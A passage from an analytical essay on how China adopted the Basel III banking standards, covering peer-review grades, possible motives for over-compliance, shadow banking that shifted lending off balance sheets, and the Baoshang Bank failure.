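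Capital rules have to work in bad times, so it is reasonable to object that weighting the effect by its probability makes a rule that fails then look better than it is. But even without the weighting, the effect is 15 basis points, which is modest compared with the 50 basis points of extra common equity that China required.

### The downgrades of 2017

Moody's cut China's rating by one notch on 24 May 2017 and S&P did the same on 21 September. Fitch already had China at A+. Where three agencies rate a government, the Basel rule is to convert each rating into a risk weight, take the two lowest weights and apply the higher of those two. Moody's writes AA− as Aa3 and A+ as A1, so for claims on Chinese banks the rule gives:

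| Period | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Two lowest | Weight to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2013 review | Aa3: 20% | AA−: 20% | A+: 50% | 20%, 20% | 20% |
| From 24 May 2017 | A1: 50% | AA−: 20% | A+: 50% | 20%, 50% | 50% |
| From 21 September 2017 | A1: 50% | A+: 50% | A+: 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% |

Moody's decision was enough to open the gap, about ten months after the end of the three-year period the reviewers had considered. Under the Basel text, China could choose to keep the 20% weight on claims of three months or less in its own currency, but not on longer claims.

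The CBRC had told the reviewers in 2013 that it was willing to revise the rules if China's rating changed significantly. But the 25% weight remained in the Capital Rules until the end of 2023. So for more than six years, China's rule on this point was weaker than the Basel standard, and China kept its "compliant" grade.

It is harder to say how much this raised the banks' ratios, because the estimate of 15 basis points used 2012 balance sheets. By 2013, six banks had also applied to use their own credit risk models, and the fixed weight would no longer directly determine the requirement for any claims they moved to those models.

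The suggested follow-up review of China's capital rules never took place. The Basel Committee's list of assessments includes only the 2013 review of those rules, whereas Japan's capital rules had a follow-up in 2016. Members usually report on their own progress instead, and China did so every March from 2015 to 2019. The 2018 and 2019 reports each described the position at the end of the previous year, so they were the first to cover the period after the downgrades.

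These self-reports are weak evidence that a country has closed its gaps. The national authorities write them, and the Basel Committee (2018) said it had not reviewed or evaluated them. The standard form also makes it easy to omit a problem. According to the American self-report for 2018, one of the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments*, authorities fill in the main table only for findings on which they have acted, and may describe their plans for the others in a second part. The United States repeated what it had written for 2016 about its capital rules and said it had nothing new to report.

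The Basel Committee (2019) announced another round of self-reports for 2020, but its current list has none from any member after March 2019.

### Missed deadlines and the rules of 2024

After its early start, China fell behind on several standards. It introduced the net stable funding ratio in July 2018, six months late. A new method for measuring counterparty risk in derivatives took effect in January 2019, two years late. Revised rules on securitisation were due in January 2018, but China did not apply them until 2024. Its rules on large exposures, however, took effect in July 2018, six months before the deadline.

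Such delays were common among members. The United States and the European Union introduced the net stable funding ratio only in mid-2021, three years after China.

China put its final Basel III rules into effect on 1 January 2024, a year late. The authorities had published a draft in February 2023 and the final version on 1 November that year. Caixin Global's *What China’s New Capital Rules Mean for Banks* (2023) calls the rules the first comprehensive update since 2012. The European Union began to apply most of its version in January 2025, while American regulators have so far only proposed theirs.

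The Chinese regulator had peer review in mind when it drew up the rules. Its explanation of the reform mentioned that the Committee would assess whether members had adopted the new standards fully, consistently and on time, according to China Banking News' *China’s Banking Regulators Commit to Launch of a “Chinese Edition” of Basel III by 2024*.

The 2012 rules had treated all commercial banks much alike. Those of 2024 divide them into three tiers, according to their assets on and off the balance sheet and their foreign business:

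| Tier | Which banks | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First | At least 500 billion yuan of assets, or foreign claims and debts of at least 30 billion yuan that also equal at least 10% of assets | Closest to the full Basel text |
| Second | Other banks with at least 10 billion yuan of assets, and smaller ones with any foreign business | Simplified |
| Third | Less than 10 billion yuan of assets and no foreign business | Simplest |

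Caixin Global reported that the aim was to simplify compliance for smaller lenders. This need not count against China in a review, since the Committee's standards are for internationally active banks.

China also relaxed some rules that had been stricter than Basel required. An analyst quoted in China Banking News' *Can China's new Basel-based capital rules prevent a Silicon Valley Bank-style incident?* judged the final rules slightly looser than the draft. First-tier banks now apply a risk weight of 20% to home loans worth no more than half the property's value, the same as in final Basel III. The draft had proposed 40%, and the 2012 rules had set 50% for all home loans. The risk weight for some stakes in companies fell from 400% to 250%.

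The rules on lending between banks became stricter, as CreditSights' *Chinese Banks* noted of the draft. Instead of using one fixed weight, the regulator now sets the weight by the borrowing bank's own financial strength, which final Basel III allows. For claims of more than three months, the weight is 40% if the borrowing bank is in the top grade, or 30% if it has especially high capital. At 40%, the 100 of claims in the earlier example need 3.2 of capital instead of 2.0. This closed the gap that the downgrade had opened, and another downgrade of the government would not reopen it, because the weight no longer depends on the government's rating.

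### China's grades beside American and European ones

China has had four more reviews since 2013, all covering standards other than the risk-weighted capital rules. Its rules for G-SIBs got the top grade in June 2016, according to the abstract in Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D373*.

The review of China's liquidity coverage rules followed in July 2017. The rules applied to the 70 banks with assets of at least 200 billion yuan, which together held about 90% of the banking system's assets. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2017) reports no gaps. The reviewers suggested only that the text could be clearer in three places. China had left out some provisions on prime brokerage (services for hedge funds and similar investors), but Chinese law does not allow banks to offer it.

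In November 2019 the Basel Committee published two further reviews. It graded China "compliant" on the net stable funding ratio in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2019) and on large exposures in a separate report.

On three subjects, the Committee reviewed China, the United States and the European Union within about 15 months of each other:

| Subject | China | United States | European Union |
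|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Compliant (2013) | Largely compliant (2014) | Materially non-compliant (2014) |
| G-SIB rules | Compliant (2016) | Compliant (2016) | Compliant (2016) |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Compliant (2017) | Compliant (2017) | Largely compliant (2017) |

The reviews of the net stable funding ratio and large exposures rules were further apart. The European reviews came out in July 2022 and the American ones in July 2023, both more than two and a half years after China's.

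China's grades on these three subjects are at least as good as those of the European Union and the United States, which had argued most over Basel III. The EU's low grade for capital owed much to its political choice to exempt banks' derivatives with many ordinary companies from a new capital charge for the risk that the other party's credit worsens. In the United States, Congress had told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings, so their securitisation rules differed from the Basel text, which used ratings.

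Both cases show that a powerful member may keep a deviation it wants and accept a worse grade. China did this too, on a smaller scale, when it left its risk weights and disclosure rules uncorrected in 2013. The American and European grades do not mean that banks there had less capital than Chinese banks.

The comparison also makes China look somewhat better than it should, because its banks did so little of the complex business that caused trouble elsewhere. A country can earn the top grade either by banning a product or by writing a good rule for it, and a ban is easier to write.

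The United States, like China, changed its domestic rules after foreign officials compared them with a shared text. The Basel Committee published a long list of American corrections to gaps found in the 2014 review. Most of the corrections were in a rule that the banking agencies issued in July 2015. Several added missing conditions for banks' own risk models, much like China's corrections two years earlier.

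### Reviews still to come

Nobody outside China has yet graded its rules for final Basel III. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) groups China with the United States, the European Union and Indonesia for reviews of the leverage ratio, with reports due in the second quarter of 2027. China's review will be the first to grade a Chinese leverage requirement that dates from 2011.

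The review of the new risk weights will take longer. The reports on the United States and the European Union are due in the second quarter of 2029, and the one on China in the fourth. By then Chinese banks will have used the new weights for almost six years.

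## Why did China comply, and even go further than required?

An influential theory implied that China would neither comply nor go further than required. The political scientist Daniel Drezner set it out in his book *All Politics Is Global* and summarised it in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). He argued that governments that regulate large markets write the rules that everyone else follows. In 2007 that meant the United States and the European Union. In his view, global rules work when these great powers agree, but no international organisation can make up for it when they disagree.

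Whether great powers agree depends largely on adjustment costs, the costs of changing rules that domestic industries have built their businesses around. If those costs are high enough, even globalisation will not make a great power cooperate. One of Drezner's examples is genetically modified food. American and European farmers, firms and consumers had too much invested in their own rules for either side to give way, so some other countries followed the American rules and others the European ones.

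Lin (2014), in *The Impacts of Rising China on Global Economic Governance*, sets out the theory's possible outcomes in a grid, which looks like this in simplified form:

| | Other countries share the great powers' interests | Other countries' interests conflict with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards | Club standards, set by the great powers in small groups |
| Great powers conflict | Rival standards, one for each power | Sham standards, which nobody enforces |

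Drezner treated the financial standards that followed the crises of the 1990s as a club case, in which rich countries set rules through small bodies of their own. They did this because the American and European governments wanted strict rules, while banks in developing countries faced high costs. It follows that if a developing country became a great power and still faced those costs, the great powers would be in conflict with each other. According to Knaack, Drezner thought China had already reached that point, with interests clearly different from those of the rich countries, and so expected rival standards or sham ones.

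Yet China proposed no rival to Basel III, and its rules for its own banks were stricter than the Committee's. Drezner's theory may still explain why China complied. China's financial market was small by international standards, so in banking it may not have been a great power in Drezner's sense. And if complying cost its banks little, the theory would predict compliance. But the theory doesn't explain why China went further than required. Drezner soon became more optimistic about economic cooperation in general, concluding in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012) that international institutions had performed "contrary to expectations" after the 2008 crisis.

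Knaack tried to explain why China went beyond the minimum. He read public reports and the financial press. He also read internal journals from two government research institutes, one under the State Council and one at the central bank, which showed him what policymakers were telling each other. He then checked his findings by interviewing 12 financial regulators in mainland China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union between 2012 and 2015. That is a small number, and the interviews he quotes took place after China had issued its rules, when officials had reason to make the decision look good. He warns that China is "only one data point", too little to prove or disprove any theory of global regulation.

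### Compliance was cheap

Higher capital requirements hurt banks that are short of capital, and by 2010 China's big banks had plenty. A decade earlier they had been in terrible shape, after years of lending on political orders or through personal connections. The state injected capital in 1998 and again in 2003. It then prepared the four largest banks for stock market listings, which raised a total of $74 billion between 2005 and 2010.

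China's turnaround was recent and fast. Walter (2014), in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, cites CBRC figures showing that banks meeting even the old Basel I minimum held just 0.6% of the banking system's assets in 2003. By the end of 2008, banks meeting it held 99.9%.

Chinese banks also had a protected income. The authorities fixed interest rates on loans and deposits so that banks earned a margin of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points until 2009 and 2 to 2.5 points afterwards, compared with an average of about 1.45 points elsewhere. For every 100 of loans, a bank with a margin of 2.5 rather than 1.45 could add about 1 more to its capital each year if it kept the extra income, which is a lot when the minimum is 8. Depositors in effect paid for this by earning less on their savings.

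Knaack reports that Chinese banks met all the Basel III capital requirements by September 2012, while Western banks had pressed for a transition lasting until the end of 2018. Bank of China also had relatively low leverage. Walter reproduces figures from an American regulator showing that its equity was 6.7% of its assets at the end of 2013, compared with an average of 4.1% for large banks outside the United States and 2.1% for Deutsche Bank.

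Political resistance was also weak. Domestic banks held almost 98% of the Chinese market and the state owned most of the major ones, so the regulator did not face the kind of lobbying that American and European regulators did.

Chinese banks raised capital easily, so we can't reject low cost as an explanation. But low cost explains only why China was able to adopt rules stricter than the minimum, not why it chose to, since it could have adopted the minimum instead.

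### A brake on lending

Knaack borrows the political scientist Victor Shih's idea that two loose groups compete over Chinese banking policy. "Generalists" want fast local growth and the loans to pay for it, while "technocrats" care more about stable prices and sound banks. In the early 2000s the technocrats had more influence, and they cleaned up the state banks.

The global crisis reversed this. The government responded with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion), much of which went through the banks. Outstanding yuan loans grew by 33% in 2009. Many of the loans went to companies that local governments had set up to finance construction, and rumours spread that borrowers would never repay much of the money.

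Basel III arrived at a good time for officials who wanted to rein in bank lending, because a minimum capital ratio limits how fast a bank can expand its lending without raising capital. If a bank with 12 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets expands those assets by 33% and adds no capital, its ratio falls from 12% to about 9%. An international standard was also harder to undo than a domestic rule, since foreign reviewers would notice if a later government weakened it.

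Walter, who interviewed Chinese officials and bankers from 2008 onwards, also thinks domestic worries were the main reason. In his view, China went modestly beyond the requirements mainly to offset the damage the lending boom might cause. Chinese leaders had already been using Basel standards to push for bank reform since the mid-1990s, though enforcement was weak at first.

This explanation is in some tension with the previous one, because the rules could not have much restrained banks that already had far more capital than required. They probably mattered as a limit on future growth. China's 17 biggest banks had equity of about 6% of assets in 2010, against the new 4% leverage minimum. Without adding capital, a bank at 6% could increase its assets by half before it reached the limit. If its assets grew at the pace of lending in 2009, that would take less than a year and a half. Retained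 profits would give it longer, but another boom on that scale could still bring it up against the limit.

The technocrats also had stronger tools that didn't depend on a foreign standard. Between 2010 and June 2011, the central bank raised the share of deposits that banks must keep with it in six steps, to a record 21.5% for the major banks. Basel III was therefore at most one of several limits on lending, although a more lasting one.

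The authorities also loosened this restraint under pressure. In August 2011, Walter writes, the CBRC announced that the five biggest banks would have to meet its new capital requirements by the end of 2013 and the others by the end of 2016. As the economy slowed, pressure to relax grew, and the authorities moved the final deadline for common equity to the end of 2018, although the banks' average common equity ratio was already about 10% by 2012. Walter calls this a retreat and concludes that even a powerful government finds it hard to commit itself to strict bank rules. But the retreat was over timing, and the CBRC kept the higher ratios when it issued the Capital Rules in June 2012.

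### A reputation abroad

Knaack gives most weight to a different motive, which was Chinese banks' desire to expand overseas. To do that, they needed licences from foreign regulators and trust from foreign investors. Their history did not inspire trust, because the big state banks had been technically bankrupt in 1998 and 2003. Praise from the Chinese authorities carried little weight because the state was both the banks' regulator and their main owner. Following foreign rules, and having foreign reviewers check them, was one of the few ways the banks could show they were sound.

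The interviews support this. An American regulator told Knaack that everyone he knew of was very sceptical of Chinese data. A Chinese regulator recalled that US authorities had long refused to let Chinese banks open branches, saying that China regulated them poorly. When asked why China had tightened its rules so much, the same official answered, "It's international", and said that foreign regulators noticed how much progress their Chinese colleagues had made. A Hong Kong regulator thought that mainland officials wanted other members to take them more seriously than they took other developing countries.

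Statistical evidence from elsewhere also fits Knaack's mechanism. In *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, Jones and Zeitz (2019) studied how far about 100 jurisdictions had adopted Basel II, focusing on those outside the Committee. They found that regulators tended to follow the earlier choices of countries where their own banks operated, even after allowing for other economic ties and the influence of the IMF. China, however, was no longer an outsider after it joined the Committee in 2009.

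A concern for reputation explains less clearly why China adopted rules stricter than the minimum. Knaack argues that Chinese banks started with so little credibility that ordinary compliance would not have convinced anyone. Yet the stricter rules did not raise China's RCAP grade. The 2013 review did list 17 points on which China was stricter, so foreign supervisors could at least see them.

### ICBC buys an American bank

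Knaack's main example is ICBC, China's largest bank. In January 2011 it agreed to buy 80% of the American business of Bank of East Asia, a Hong Kong bank. In Knaack's account, the Federal Reserve blocked the purchase that year over concerns about regulation, then approved it in the summer of 2012, as the CBRC issued its stricter version of Basel III.

The Federal Reserve (2011) listed ICBC's application among its filings for the week ending 16 April 2011. *Federal Reserve Approval of ICBC Acquisition Clears the Way for Chinese Bank* (Patrikis, Reiss and Zou, 2012), written by ICBC's own lawyers, dates the application to 8 April and mentions no refusal. The Fed approved it on 9 May 2012, so it seems to have waited 13 months rather than been refused in 2011. The approval came a month before the CBRC issued its Capital Rules, so the Fed cannot have based its decision on those rules, though it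 could have known of the CBRC's announcement the year before.

The main obstacle was a legal test. A foreign bank could take over an American one only if the Fed found that the foreign bank's home authorities supervised it comprehensively, including its business abroad. An analyst told CNNMoney (2012) that the issue had been whether the Fed "would bless the Chinese regulatory system". Since 2007 the Fed had let Chinese banks open branches under an exception for countries still working towards the standard, which didn't cover buying an American bank.

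The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2012) finds that Chinese supervision had improved enough to meet the Fed's standard. It cites the CBRC's inspections, its powers to punish banks and a recent IMF assessment that rated consolidated supervision in China as "of high quality". It describes Chinese capital rules as based on Basel I, with some elements of Basel II. It also mentions that China had tightened its capital requirements and supported Basel III, but only among many other points. So China's standing with foreign supervisors mattered, and the Fed judged it partly by the Basel Committee's principles for good supervision. Nothing in the order suggests that exceeding Basel III was decisive.

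Diplomacy may also have helped. Senior officials from both governments met in Beijing the week before the approval. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint U.S.-China Economic Track Fact Sheet* (2012), dated 4 May, the United States welcomed China's progress on consolidated supervision and said its authorities would try to act "expeditiously" on Chinese banks' applications. China promised in the same document to let foreign investors own up to 49% of securities joint ventures. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the American statement as a commitment to speed up the reviews.

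Lael Brainard, a senior Treasury official, called the Fed's process "independent" of the administration's policies when reporters asked about this, according to American Banker's *Fed Approves Chinese Bank Expansion in U.S*. The Fed's five board members voted unanimously, and their decision may have had nothing to do with the talks. Better supervision, a favourable IMF report, tighter capital requirements and a diplomatic bargain all came within about a year of each other, and we cannot tell from the order of events which mattered most.

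### Contact with foreign supervisors

Officials may also have changed their minds. They met foreign supervisors regularly after 2009, and people who work together on technical problems often come to see them in similar ways. Newcomers may be especially open to this. Officials also had a good deal of contact with foreign supervisors outside Basel. In November 2009, for example, the CBRC hosted a meeting of ICBC's supervisors from different countries, including American regulators. By 2012, according to the Federal Reserve, the CBRC had arrangements for cooperating with supervisors in at least 25 other countries.

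Jones and Zeitz find that regulators outside the Committee also tended to follow their peers in international networks. But they measured what regulators adopted, which does not show what regulators believed. Officials may copy respected colleagues because they find them persuasive or because resembling them looks good, and the second motive is again reputation.

The timing also makes it hard to argue that contact with other Committee members was the main reason. In October 2009, only seven months after China joined, the CBRC was already telling banks to prepare for higher capital requirements, and Chinese reformers had been using Basel standards for years. Contact probably helped them write better rules, but they seem to have wanted stronger banks before China joined.

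### Why shadow banking was different

China was much less enthusiastic about the global effort to regulate shadow banking than about the Basel rules. Chinese scholars and policymakers argued that tighter international rules did not suit the country's circumstances. The comparison is useful because many features of China's political system were the same in both cases.

Knaack argues that shadow-banking rules would have hurt China a lot and done little for its reputation. Small and medium-sized businesses struggled to get bank loans, and savers wanted better returns than deposits offered. Shadow banking served both groups, and by 2013 it supplied 30% of new credit, up from 23% the year before. As for reputation, a foreign regulator deciding whether to license ICBC would care mainly about the rules for banks.

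The comparison suggests that regular contact was not enough, because China also belonged to the FSB and meetings there did not produce the same enthusiasm. The comparison also weakens the idea that worries about credit were enough. Technocrats had good reason to want control over lending outside the banks, which interfered with monetary policy, but they did not get that control where many people would have lost from it.

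However, the contrast doesn't show whether cost or reputation explains the result, because costs were high and reputational gains were low. Knaack calls his analysis of it preliminary. Shadow banking also had less of a standard to comply with. James and Quaglia (2023), in *Why are international standards not set*, treat it as a "weak" case of international rule-making in general, so part of the difference may have had nothing to do with China.

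### India and other strict regulators

Knaack identifies India as the only other developing country that made its rules stricter than Basel III. N. S. Vishwanathan, a senior official at India's central bank, gave a reason much like China's in 2015. He said that even a perception of lower standards would put Indian banks at a competitive disadvantage globally, especially since the Committee publishes its peer reviews.

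India is a democracy and also went further than required, which suggests that over-compliance does not depend on one-party rule or a struggle between Communist Party factions. But the speech shows only how one official justified the policy. Knaack did not study India's decision or give figures on what the rules cost Indian banks, and India could have had different reasons from China's.

Over-compliance may also be more common than his account suggests. Walter names the Philippines and Mongolia among the countries that planned to exceed parts of Basel III. In 2010, under the older standards, 53 of the 132 countries in his data required more than the 8% minimum for total capital, and many of them were poor. Such governments may be unable to afford a bank rescue or may distrust banks' figures for bad loans, so they require more capital. China's extra half point of common equity is therefore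 not very surprising.

### Which motives needed good relations?

China probably would not have complied if the costs had been high. It held back on shadow banking, where costs were high, and relaxed its timetable for banks when growth slowed.

China seems to have gone further mainly for domestic reasons, since it also applied the stricter ratios to hundreds of small domestic lenders that didn't need a reputation abroad. Switzerland and the United States, by contrast, aimed their toughest capital or leverage requirements at their largest banks. China could have done the same if it had cared only about foreign licences. Reputation better explains why Chinese officials expressed their domestic aims in Basel's terms and submitted the result to foreign review.

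The low cost of compliance and the domestic fight over lending did not depend on friendly relations with Washington. Chinese banks would have had the same capital, and Chinese technocrats would have had the same worries, if the two governments had been openly hostile. But the technocrats needed a foreign standard that their opponents respected, and one associated with a hostile power might have been less useful to them.

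The reputational benefit of complying depended much more on good relations. A record of sound regulation helps a Chinese bank abroad only if the host country decides whether to admit it on regulatory grounds. In the May 2012 fact sheet, the U.S. Department of the Treasury promised to judge Chinese banks by the same prudential standards as other foreign banks, and it welcomed investment from state-owned companies. A government that kept Chinese state banks out for security reasons would remove much of this benefit, however strict China's capital rules were.

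Walter adds that after the 2008 crisis, Chinese officials also wanted America and Europe to regulate their banks more strictly. In 2011 it was uncertain whether the United States would implement Basel III, and Beijing had seen with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change how rich countries could use Chinese inaction as a reason to stay out themselves. Moving early denied them that excuse. This reason for moving quickly weakened as the risk of American defection fell. Such a motive could exist between rivals because China needed only to believe that American bank failures would damage it too, not to trust the United States.

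## Did compliant rules make China's banks safer?

The foreign team that graded China's capital rules for the Basel Committee did not assess whether the rules made banks safer. Its report, *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013), excludes loan classification, the quality of supervision, how much capital individual banks had, how they calculated their ratios and how sound the banking system was. China's grade would therefore have been the same even if a bank had reported a false ratio and a local supervisor had ignored it.

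### What else the reviewers left out

The graded rules also did not cover the three policy banks (China Development Bank, the Export-Import Bank of China and the Agricultural Development Bank of China), which left out some of China's most politically directed lending. This exclusion is easy to defend, because the banks take no deposits and the finance ministry covers their losses, so a capital ratio is of little use in judging them.

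The reviewers also left open a question about ownership. Chinese commercial banks usually belonged to large, diversified groups that the CBRC did not supervise directly. The Basel standards do not say clearly how far up such a group the rules should reach, so the reviewers decided they could not assess this. They did note as safeguards that the CBRC limited banks' dealings with their shareholders and that anyone who wanted 5% or more of a bank needed its approval.

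A third omission, wealth management products, involved much more of the public's money. These are savings products that banks sell as a higher-paying alternative to deposits, and they had grown quickly. The reviewers asked the CBRC whether the products resembled securitisations, for which Basel has detailed rules. The CBRC said that banks did not divide the products' credit risk into safer and riskier layers and did not promise to provide them with emergency cash. Based on that answer, the reviewers left the products out of their review of the securitisation rules.

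The CBRC added that it applied the ordinary credit-risk rules to products on a bank's balance sheet. But a bank could keep a product off its balance sheet if the bank did not formally guarantee the saver's money.

### How a strict rule can move lending elsewhere

In *Liquidity Rules and Credit Booms*, Hachem and Song (2016) studied a rule that limited Chinese banks' loans to 75% of their deposits. It was meant to ensure that banks had cash left when depositors withdrew money. Regulators had long neglected the rule but began to enforce it around 2008. Hachem and Song report that in 2007 the joint-stock banks, a group of 12 mid-sized lenders that operate nationally, lent an average of 86% of their deposits.

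Take a bank with 100 of deposits, 86 of loans and 14 of cash and other liquid assets. To obey the rule, it could cut its loans by 11. Or it could do the following:

1. The bank offers a wealth management product that pays more than a deposit but carries no formal guarantee.
2. Savers move 44 from their deposits into the product, which the bank leaves off its balance sheet.
3. A trust company or similar vehicle lends out the 44, including to borrowers the bank can no longer serve.
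4. The bank now has 56 of deposits and 42 of loans, so its ratio is exactly 75%.

Total lending is still 86, and only 14 of liquid assets still back 100 of savings. If the bank would in practice rescue savers who lost money on the product, it also bears much the same risk as before. Hachem and Song note that people in China generally believed banks would back these products, whatever the contract said.

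The same manoeuvre weakens a capital rule. At a risk weight of 100% and a minimum ratio of 8%, the bank must hold capital of 6.9 against loans of 86, but only 3.4 against loans of 42. Its capital requirement has halved even though no borrower has repaid anything.

### How much lending moved?

China's debt rose from 110% of GDP in 2007 to 200% in 2014. Hachem and Song wanted to know how much of this credit boom the 75% rule could explain. They built a model with one large bank, representing the four biggest state-owned banks, and many small ones. They fitted it to 2007 data, then tightened the rule while keeping almost everything else the same.

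In the model, total credit rose by 6.2 percentage points relative to total savings. The actual rise was about 10 points, so stricter enforcement could account for around 60% of it. The rise had two main parts:

- **Savings moved to banks that lent more of them.** The Big Four lent only 62% of their deposits, so each 100 that moved from them to a joint-stock bank added 24 of lending. Their share of deposits fell by ten points, which added about 2.4 points to credit.
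- **The Big Four lent more of what they had left.** Their ratio of loans to deposits rose from 62% to 71%, which added about 4 points.

A slight rise in the small banks' liquid assets took away the remaining 0.2 points.

The second part depends on the Big Four's power in the market where banks lend to each other. By making these loans more expensive, the Big Four gave small banks a reason to hold more cash and compete less for savers, and could then hold less cash themselves. Hachem and Song tested for this power using more than 70,000 announcements from banks about to raise short-term money. After an announcement by one of the Big Four, the interbank interest rate rose by an average of 3.9 basis points. Announcements by joint-stock banks had no clear effect.

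The 60% estimate comes from a model, so it depends on how well the model describes Chinese banking. Hachem and Song used the Big Four's 2014 market share to set up the model, so matching that figure doesn't test it. But the model also reproduced almost exactly the rise in the Big Four's lending ratio, which they had not used to set it up. When they added the government's stimulus and changes in the money supply, the 75% rule still mattered most.

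Chen, Ren and Zha (2017), in *How Does the Interaction between China's Monetary and Regulatory Policies*, looked at a different route, entrusted lending, in which one company lends to another and a bank acts only as the go-between. On paper, the loan is not the bank's. From the end of 2009, the central bank slowed money supply growth, which made deposits scarcer. Banks close to the 75% limit had to cut their ordinary loans, and another rule barred them from lending more to risky industries.

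Chen and colleagues used two bank-level datasets to see which banks turned to entrusted lending. When money growth fell by one percentage point, the entrusted lending that non-state banks arranged rose by about 10.7%. Those banks also seem to have bought back the right to repayment and recorded it as an investment, in a category where their holdings rose by about 37.7%. At state banks, the effects were negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

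The risk therefore returned to the non-state banks' balance sheets, where it didn't appear as loans. More than 60% of entrusted loans went to property and industries with too much capacity.

A third study puts less weight on regulation. According to *In the Shadow of Banks*, the global financial crisis slowed the inflow of deposits from abroad just as the stimulus required banks to lend more, so they competed harder for savings. Both pressures were especially strong at one big state bank, and smaller banks whose branches overlapped with its network came to rely more on wealth management products. In periods of stress, these smaller banks paid more to borrow from other banks and their shares did worse. Investors therefore seem to have treated the products as the banks' own risk, although the CBRC had told the reviewers that banks provided no emergency cash to the products.

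The Chinese evidence shows that banks could meet a ratio exactly while the risk it was meant to limit continued elsewhere. But none of these studies shows that Basel III itself caused the growth of shadow banking, and the lending limits that the first two examined were China's own. The problem is not unique to China. VoxChina's *Fiscal Stimulus, Deposit Competition, and the Rise of Shadow Banking* cites research finding that online and other non-bank lenders partly filled the gap after bank regulation tightened.

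### The charge of mock compliance

A harsher criticism is that China's compliance was partly for show. Walter developed the concept of mock compliance in earlier work on East Asian countries that adopted Western financial standards after their 1997 crisis. He expected it where real compliance would cost domestic firms a lot and outsiders would struggle to tell whether firms were complying. The political scientist Andreas Nölke applied the concept to China's banking rules. Knaack replied that the charge was based on suspicion.

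By Walter's criteria, the biggest banks had little reason to pretend to comply, because they already had plenty of capital. A weak local bank had much more reason, and foreign supervisors paid it less attention. The 2013 reviewers had data from only 12 large banks, while local supervisors had to enforce the Capital Rules on hundreds of others.

One way to test the charge is to look at bad loans, because a bank's capital ratio depends on how honestly it counts them. Suppose a bank reports 12 yuan of capital and 100 yuan of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. If 4 yuan of its loans are worthless and it has set nothing aside for them, its true ratio is a little over 8%. The bank can hide this by continuing to classify the loans as sound.

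The IMF and the World Bank assessed China's bank supervision in 2017. The IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance of Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2017) reports that banks could classify a loan more than 90 days overdue as "special mention", a milder category than "nonperforming", if it had good collateral. The Chinese system allowed this openly, so it was not deception, but it made low bad-loan figures less reassuring.

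The problem continued after 2017. The IMF's *Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) says that reported bad loans at the 55 largest banks had stayed below 2% of all loans for several years. But banks sold bad loans to asset management companies, possibly at inflated prices, and regulators allowed them to delay recognising losses. The IMF warned of a gradual build-up of "veiled losses".

The government encouraged some of this leniency so that banks would keep lending to struggling sectors. Such leniency can make capital ratios look better than they are, even when it isn't meant to deceive foreign reviewers.

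### Baoshang Bank

The 2019 failure of Baoshang Bank, a private lender based in Inner Mongolia, gave critics evidence to support their suspicions. In December 2015 the bank disclosed a capital ratio of 10.82% and a bad-loan ratio of 1.60% for the previous June, according to Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*, a translation of an article by Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who later ran the takeover. The capital ratio was slightly above China's combined minimum and buffer of 10.5%. The bank later withheld its annual reports for 2017 and 2018, saying it was looking for strategic investors, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019).

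Regulators took control of Baoshang Bank in May 2019 and found a shortfall of 220 billion yuan ($32 billion), about seven times its shareholders' equity of 31.8 billion yuan. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020) traces most of the shortfall to Tomorrow Holding, the conglomerate that owned 89% of the bank. Between 2005 and 2019, Baoshang lent 156 billion yuan to 209 shell companies that Tomorrow controlled, and all of those loans went bad. At the end of 2017, the bank had 290 billion yuan of bad loans and total assets of 556 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020).

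The 10.82% ratio was probably false when the bank published it, although it described the bank almost four years before the takeover and some of the losses may have come later. When investigators looked into Tomorrow in May 2017, they found that it had already taken 150 billion yuan from the bank since 2005 and had consistently failed to pay interest or principal. Zhou wrote that he could not imagine where the disclosed figures had come from.

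China's rules capped a bank's total lending to related parties at 50% of its Tier 1 capital. If Baoshang's Tier 1 capital was roughly equal to its equity, the bank could have lent about 16 billion yuan to Tomorrow and all its other related parties combined. It lent almost ten times that to Tomorrow's shell companies alone.

The rule on large shareholders was also easy to get around. Tomorrow held its stake through 35 companies, which owned about 2.6% each on average, and shareholders needed the CBRC's approval only from 5%. The IMF had pointed out this weakness in December 2017, some 17 months before the takeover, writing that Chinese law did not cover indirect control and that such changes of ownership would therefore remain outside the CBRC's authority.

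Local supervision also failed. Zhou describes senior officials at the CBRC's Inner Mongolia office who took bribes, interfered in the bank's appointments and contracts, and in some cases obtained huge loans from it through companies they controlled. An RCAP team would not have found this, because its task was to compare texts in Beijing.

The public absorbed most of the bank's losses, which its capital was supposed to absorb. The authorities used about 170 billion yuan of public funds after private investors refused to take part. Individual depositors got all their money back, larger creditors got 90%, and shareholders lost everything.

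Baoshang was a clear case of mock compliance by a bank and its local supervisors. It is weaker evidence against the national authorities, who investigated the owner, closed the bank and published much of what they found. They also made large creditors bear some losses, although many people had assumed the state would always rescue a bank. But they acted only after the abuse had gone on for more than a decade.

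It is hard to know how typical the bank was. Its assets were less than half a percent of the 129 trillion yuan that Chinese commercial banks had held in 2012. *Officials take over troubled Chinese bank* (2019), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, also blames the bank's rapid growth and heavy borrowing from other banks, which are more ordinary problems than theft. But Zhou says insiders had also taken control of two other troubled lenders, Bank of Jinzhou and Hengfeng Bank.

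### What the IMF examined

The IMF's 2017 assessment covered how the CBRC worked as well as its written rules. Overall, the IMF found a high degree of compliance with the Basel Core Principles, the Committee's standards for good supervision, and praised the CBRC's inspections and data.

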